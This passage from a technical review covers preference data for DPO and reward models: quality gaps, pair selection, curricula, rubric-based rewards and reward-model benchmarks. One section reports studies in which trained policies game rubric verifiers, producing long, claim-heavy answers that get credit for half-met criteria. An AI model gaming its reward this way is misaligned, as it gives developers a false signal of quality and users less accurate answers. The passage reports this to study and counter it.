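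He and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than the gap. With the same distribution of gaps, training on pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less. When they added their recommendations to a recipe one at a time, moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and high-scoring chosen answers raised it by another 1.36.

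Differences between prompts may explain much of the harm from wide gaps. A gap of 4 or more can occur only on a prompt where at least one answer is poor, so the wide-gap group probably contained different prompts from the others. He and colleagues found separately that prompts on which the models' scores varied little made better training data than prompts on which they varied more, by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* ruled out differences between prompts by keeping the chosen answers the same when widening the gap, and the wider gap helped slightly.

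The two studies also disagree about which model should write the rejected answers. He et al. took high-scoring answers from other models as chosen and low-scoring answers from the starting policy as rejected. The trained policy averaged 15.88 on three benchmarks, compared with 29.39 when answers from either source could be chosen or rejected. Yet *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports success with chosen answers from elsewhere and rejected answers generated by the current policy as it changed during training. Once that policy writes like the chosen answers, its new rejected answers resemble them, and the two sides of each pair largely cancel. A fixed set of old rejected answers instead keeps pushing the policy away from what it used to write.

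### Easy pairs and clear pairs

Some developers start with an existing dataset and keep only part of it. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, selected pairs without a judge, using only the reference model's probabilities. For each answer they divided the log-probability by the length, then kept the pairs in which these two figures were far apart:

| log π_ref(chosen) / length(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected) / length(rejected) | ≥ δ

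The direction of the difference didn't matter, so a pair could pass even if the reference model gave the worse answer a higher probability. Pairs that passed a higher threshold δ also had a wider average gap in GPT-4's ratings.

Llama-3-8B scored 7.40 on MT-Bench after DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 7.80 after DPO on the selected 31 per cent. Mistral 7B gained at most 0.17, with 70 per cent of the data, and Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 0.14, with 57 per cent. No threshold was best for all three models. The baseline was the full dataset, not a random subset of the same size, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. A large difference in probability can also mean that one answer has an unfamiliar style.

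In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) selected pairs by how hard they were to learn. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times with different splits, averaged the losses, and counted pairs with a high average loss as difficult. Models of different sizes and families learned the pairs in a similar order, so difficulty seems to be a fairly stable property of a pair.

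Training on the easier half of UltraFeedback gave Mistral 7B a length-adjusted win rate of 27.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 per cent for ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B reached 24.9 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent. The figures for ordinary DPO came from another team, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate test with a smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs exceed what a small model can learn.

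They argue that wrong labels are not the main cause, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs didn't help. But this is a weak test, because if a third of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave two thirds wrong. The examples they print suggest that wrong labels do play a part. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answer is full of giggling and bouncing, while in some of the hardest pairs, the label is plainly wrong or the preferred answer has that same childish style.

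Gao and colleagues' most useful finding for choosing a gap is that neither the difference in reward scores nor that in GPT-4's ratings reliably separated easy pairs from difficult ones. A pair can have a wide quality gap and still be hard to learn, for example if the rejected answer contains an arithmetic mistake that a small model can't detect. Removing the difficult pairs would then remove the pairs that teach arithmetic. Mistral 7B scored 30.4 per cent on school mathematics after ordinary DPO, but 14.5 per cent after training on the easier half of the data. Keeping 60 per cent of the data brought the score back to 28.6. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format. Diwan and colleagues, by contrast, saw their largest gains in coding, mathematics and reasoning, so the two selection rules evidently keep different pairs.

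### Comparing the gaps

These studies measure the gap on different scales, so three standard deviations among one policy's answers, 3 Skywork points and 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9 are not equivalent. Answers from 17 models probably vary more than answers from one, so a "wide" gap for He and colleagues may be wider than any in Xiao and colleagues' 200 samples. Geng and colleagues' gains levelled off at a gap of 0.55 points, but that gap is the difference between two models' average scores.

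In most of these experiments, the same model's scores also determined which answers were paired and how wide the gap was, so part of a wide measured gap is that model's scoring error, as with West-of-N pairs. This may be why choosing the best of 400 answers worked no better than choosing one at μ + 2σ when the rejected answer was at μ − σ or μ − 2σ. Relying on one model's scores also makes a figure such as 4σ specific to that model. Xiao and colleagues used Skywork to check their rule for sampling more answers, but not the full set of pairings.

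In DPO, if the policy writes both answers, the rejected one should be average or somewhat below, not the very worst sample. If better models write the chosen answers, improving those answers helps more than making the rejected ones worse. In both settings, a narrow gap between two of the best available answers gave weaker results than a moderate gap.

### Moving from wide gaps to narrow ones

A curriculum presents training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. In *Curry-DPO*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) form several pairs from the ranked answers to each prompt and train first on those with the widest quality gap, then on narrower ones. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) does the same for image generators. A reward model ranks the images for each prompt, and training starts with pairs from distant ranks,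 where the better image should be obvious, then moves to neighbouring ranks.

Pattnaik and colleagues report better results than with ordinary DPO, but Gao and colleagues point out that the Pattnaik method also uses more pairs per prompt and updates the reference model during training. Either change could help even if the pairs were in random order. When a developer replaces the reference model with the current policy, every implicit margin returns to zero and every pair's weight returns to 0.5. The drift penalty then measures distance from the new reference model, so the policy can move further from the original model than ordinary DPO would let it. A fair comparison would use the same pairs in random order, with the same updates to the reference model.

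Gao and colleagues tested order more directly, but they ordered pairs by difficulty instead of quality gap. Sorting the easy pairs from easiest to hardest gave about the same performance as shuffling them. Performance fell when training continued into the difficult pairs, and neither mixing in random pairs nor changing the learning rate prevented this. Almost all of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

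In the last stage of a gap curriculum, DPO trains on pairs of good answers that are close in quality. If the policy's internal states for the two answers are also similar, both can become less likely. A developer could keep only the narrow-gap pairs with low similarity scores and stop training if the chosen answers lose probability, but neither curriculum paper tests this combination.

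## Do easy pairs prepare a reward model for the policy's best answers?

Reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so mistakes among those answers do the most harm. If the reward model puts two excellent boiler notes in the wrong order, the policy learns to write the worse one, whereas misordering two vague notes has little effect because training makes both kinds rarer. This is the main argument for training on frontier pairs, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked it out mathematically in *Chasing the Tail*.

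### Why mistakes near the top cost more

They start from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β). They measure quality by rank, so an answer with quality 0.9 is better than 90 per cent of the starting model's answers. The reward model may get the order wrong, but its scores also run evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that the trained policy's answer beats an ordinary answer from the starting model is then

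win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [ β(e^(1/β) − 1) ]

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that the reward model scores as u. A perfect reward model has q(u) = u. The weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores accounts for 63 per cent of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half for less than 1 per cent. Errors don't change how far the policy drifts from the starting model, which depends only on β. They just make the drift less useful.

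The table shows the formula's values for several kinds of error. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained policy's answers.

| β | Drift | No errors | Top tenth in random order | Top tenth reversed | Top half reversed | Top tenth right, the rest reversed |
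|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 89% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 95% | 94% | 92% | 55% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 52% | 97% |

As the last column illustrates, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly, and everything else backwards, does almost as well as a perfect one once the policy has drifted far enough. Zhang and colleagues found that when the top 40 per cent are in the right order, the win rate is close to ideal even in the worst case.

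But the table also shows that not knowing the order of the top answers lowers the win rate much less than ranking a wide band of them backwards. A policy that picks at random from the top tenth still beats 95 per cent of ordinary answers. The win rate collapses only when the errors extend far below the top. The last few points hardly matter against the starting model, but they do matter against stronger competition, since an answer at the 99th percentile beats a random one from the top tenth nine times in ten.

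The theorem also assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores. A reward model that favors longer answers breaks this assumption, because its errors depend on something other than quality. The percentiles also describe the starting model, so an answer that was in the top tenth before training may be ordinary afterwards. West-of-N's repeated rounds of sampling are one way to account for this change.

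### Learning from great answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics instead of pair labels. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then revised it to distinguish between two answers. One example concerns a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and each scored 18 out of 20, but only one called for an urgent scan. The revised rubric included the scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

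The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With four pairs, GPT-4.1 revised the rubric four times, each time using the two answers that scored highest under the current version. The answers for the most varied set came from 16 models. The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family.

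The last two columns of the table show how often the rubrics agree with GPT-4.1's preferences, first on pairs Qwen3-8B wrote, then on pairs the base model wrote. Ties count as wrong, so a figure below 50 per cent is not necessarily worse than guessing.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, stronger model's pairs | Agreement, base model's pairs |
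|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

One great pair beat one good pair in all three domains. It improved agreement mainly on the stronger model's answers, while the good pair helped slightly more on the weaker model's. In extended training on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single pair peaked early and then got worse. The better rubrics from the four diverse pairs delayed this decline until late in the run.

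GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The team chose this to rule out disagreement between two models, but the win rates therefore measure success by GPT-4.1's own standards. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, gives a more independent check. The HealthBench score was 0.291 with one good pair, 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with four great and diverse pairs.

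The experiment is weaker evidence about quality gaps than it seems. In each single-pair condition, one model wrote both answers, so neither condition had a deliberate gap. The conditions differed in how good both answers were. GPT-4.1 could also take ideas from the great answers, such as the urgent scan, without learning anything from the comparison. Testing the gap itself would require pairing a great answer with a poor one, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

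### Great answers from another model

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report an experiment closer to ordinary preference learning. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on health questions, using GPT-4.1 to label pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair came from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, in one dataset and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in another.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Policy's win rate | HealthBench |
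|---|---|---|
| The policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on the great answers produced a worse reward model than training on the policy's own mediocre ones. Adding the great answers to the policy's raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that a language model judge scores highly. The combined dataset was also twice as large, which may explain some of the increase in win rate.

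This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get frontier pairs cheaply from a stronger model, because those pairs are near the top of the stronger model's range, not the policy's. More data may help, since other teams have trained good reward models on off-policy datasets of up to 20 million samples, as Zhang and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues had only about 5,000 pairs from each source, which is a realistic number for a specialised field such as medicine.

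### Policies learn to game rubrics too

Two studies from 2026 found that policies exploit rubrics too. Rubrics were supposed to avoid this trouble, because a criterion about an urgent scan has nothing to do with style.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the verifier had just started to mark as met. With the weak verifier, the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions during training. With the strong one, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

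The most common mistake was to pass a response that met only half of a two-part criterion. For example, if a rubric asks for a note that gives the new date and apologises, the verifier passes a note that only gives the date. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and under 9 per cent on things it should avoid or get right. This weighting would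 encourage long answers full of claims, although their evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern on tests outside the training data. The training judge's score for Qwen3-8B's medical answers rose to 72 per cent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then fell. To counter this, they ignored a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. On scientific questions this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent, though the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak.

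So the gains in *Chasing the Tail* are probably real but temporary. The policy takes longer to start gaming rubrics that distinguish between great answers, but it eventually does, and a developer still needs another way to tell when to stop training.

### Does accuracy on easy pairs predict accuracy on close ones?

Many older tests of reward models paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's because such pairs are easy to label, which is also why developers use them in training. A reward model could pass these tests by recognising the strong model's style. Three newer benchmarks use harder comparisons.

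In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for most of the preferred and rejected answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled it repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. For general chat, they planted factual errors in good answers. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also sampled GPT-4o repeatedly, on difficult questions with known answers, and collected 350 pairs of right and wrong responses. *RewardBench 2* compares one good answer with three bad ones, most of them from a pool of 20 models.

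A single reward model's accuracy can vary greatly between domains. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original RM-Bench tests, was right on 95.7 per cent of the safety comparisons, where one answer typically refuses and the other complies. It was right on 69.5 per cent of the comparisons in chat, 60.6 per cent in mathematics and 54.5 per cent in code. Testing it only on safety would have badly overestimated its accuracy in the other domains.

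*RewardBench 2* has a similar contrast. In its "focus" section, the bad answers respond to a slightly altered request, much like the constructed pairs in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The top reward model scored 98.4 per cent on this section. In the section on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, the bad answers are the models' own failures, and the same model scored 66.3 per cent.

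*Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects RM-Bench scores for four Skywork reward models built on Qwen3, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose from 90.3 to 91.9 per cent when the right answer had the more elaborate style, from 78.0 to 85.7 when the styles matched, and from 54.8 to 70.1 when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The easy comparisons hardly distinguished the four models. However, "easy" here means that the right answer has the more elaborate style, not that the quality gap is wide.

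Reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench, but some of that drop is because the new test has four answers to choose from instead of two. A reward model that ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90 per cent of the time would rank it above all three bad answers only 73 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

Close pairs have also become much easier to judge. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared recent systems on all three benchmarks in *Skill-RM*. Their own system is a judge that follows a written procedure and looks up rubrics, checklists or tools as needed.

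| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model now scores far higher than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o also wrote many of the pairs, so a high score means today's reward models can judge close answers from a 2024 model, though not necessarily from a current policy.

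Training on easy pairs can carry over to these harder tests if the pairs are varied. Melikidze and colleagues' best reward model on RewardBench 2 was trained on wide-gap pairs chosen from the answers of 30 models.

### Do better benchmark scores lead to better policies?

The evidence that accuracy on close pairs helps a reward model improve a policy is mixed. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. Their scores on its benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

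Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The same study trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. If accuracy on difficult comparisons were what limited the policies, the higher-scoring reward models should have produced better ones. Perhaps training stopped before the policies had moved far enough from their starting point for the differences between these reward models to matter.

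The reward model's starting model and training prompts mattered more. Results dropped sharply when either differed from the policy's, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

Smaller studies also disagree about how useful benchmarks are. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies.

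### The policy's own answers or constructed pairs?

The importance of a shared origin relates to an older debate about on-policy data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found in 2024 that sampling from the current policy and explicitly lowering the probability of rejected answers both generally helped. On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best answers, which is when a fixed dataset is least likely to cover the right comparisons.

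Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, also found a clear advantage for fresh samples, which neither the quality nor the coverage of the fixed data could fully explain. Policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers people preferred but wrote worse answers, so a developer who measured only accuracy on pairs would have chosen the wrong policy.

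Later work has made the advice more conditional. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that on-policy data was three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. The paper explains the difference by dividing training into two stages. At first the policy benefits from diverse data, which other models can supply. Later it benefits more from high-quality data, and its own samples are the better source. The paper also proposes a way to find the boundary between the stages.

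Constructed pairs would therefore be useful early in training but poorly suited to the end. Olmo 3's training followed roughly that order, starting with pairs from a strong and a weak Qwen model and then using reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts. The second stage covered general chat as well as mathematics, code and instruction following. It still depended partly on a judge, because a language model scored the open-ended chat answers. A curriculum that moves from wide quality gaps to narrow ones is a different proposal, because a policy can write both answers in a wide-gap pair.

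The case for training in stages is weaker for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues got both their best policy and their worst reward model from pairs constructed with two Qwen models, so success with DPO doesn't show that the same pairs would be a good start for a reward model. *Chasing the Tail* came closest to testing the staged approach, but it mixed the two sources instead of using them in turn, and its result was unclear.

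### If the frontier label is a coin toss

Supporters of constructed pairs reply that a frontier pair can teach a reward model about the frontier only if somebody knows which answer is better. A label that is right 55 per cent of the time carries about 0.007 bits of information, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time carries nearly 40 times as much. Labels with a consistent bias, such as a preference for length, can be worse than no labels. In the table of errors above, a random order at the top did less harm than a reversed one.

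The best evidence for this reply comes from *JudgeBench*. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o judged 50.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues showed each pair twice with the order swapped and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25 per cent. GPT-4o did better than chance, but its labels were still far from reliable.

A model's ability to judge answers was also close to its ability to produce them. With a better prompt, GPT-4o judged 56.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, and it solved 54.6 per cent of the underlying problems when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3 per cent of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8 per cent of pairs built from its own answers. This is a serious problem for a developer whose policy may be the strongest model available, because the policy's best answers are then the ones that the available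 judges are least able to rank.

But the reply doesn't cover every frontier pair. In *JudgeBench*, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so a better judge can always score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, reached 80.9 per cent on the same pairs. When two answers are both correct and differ only in taste, a reward model should learn to score them about equally. *RewardBench 2* tests this with questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer should be larger than any difference among the right ones.

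For pairs where one answer really is better, developers can give the judge more evidence instead of widening the gap. Chen and colleagues gave their Qwen3.5-27B judge material for each question, such as reference answers, constraints or the output of a checking program, and its JudgeBench score rose from 82.1 to 89.7. How the judge received the material also mattered. When they simply added everything to an ordinary judge's prompt, its JudgeBench score rose from 80.8 to 86.6, but its RM-Bench score fell from 89.8 to 74.9. Someone also has to produce the reference answers, which is hardest for the problems the policy has only just learned to solve.
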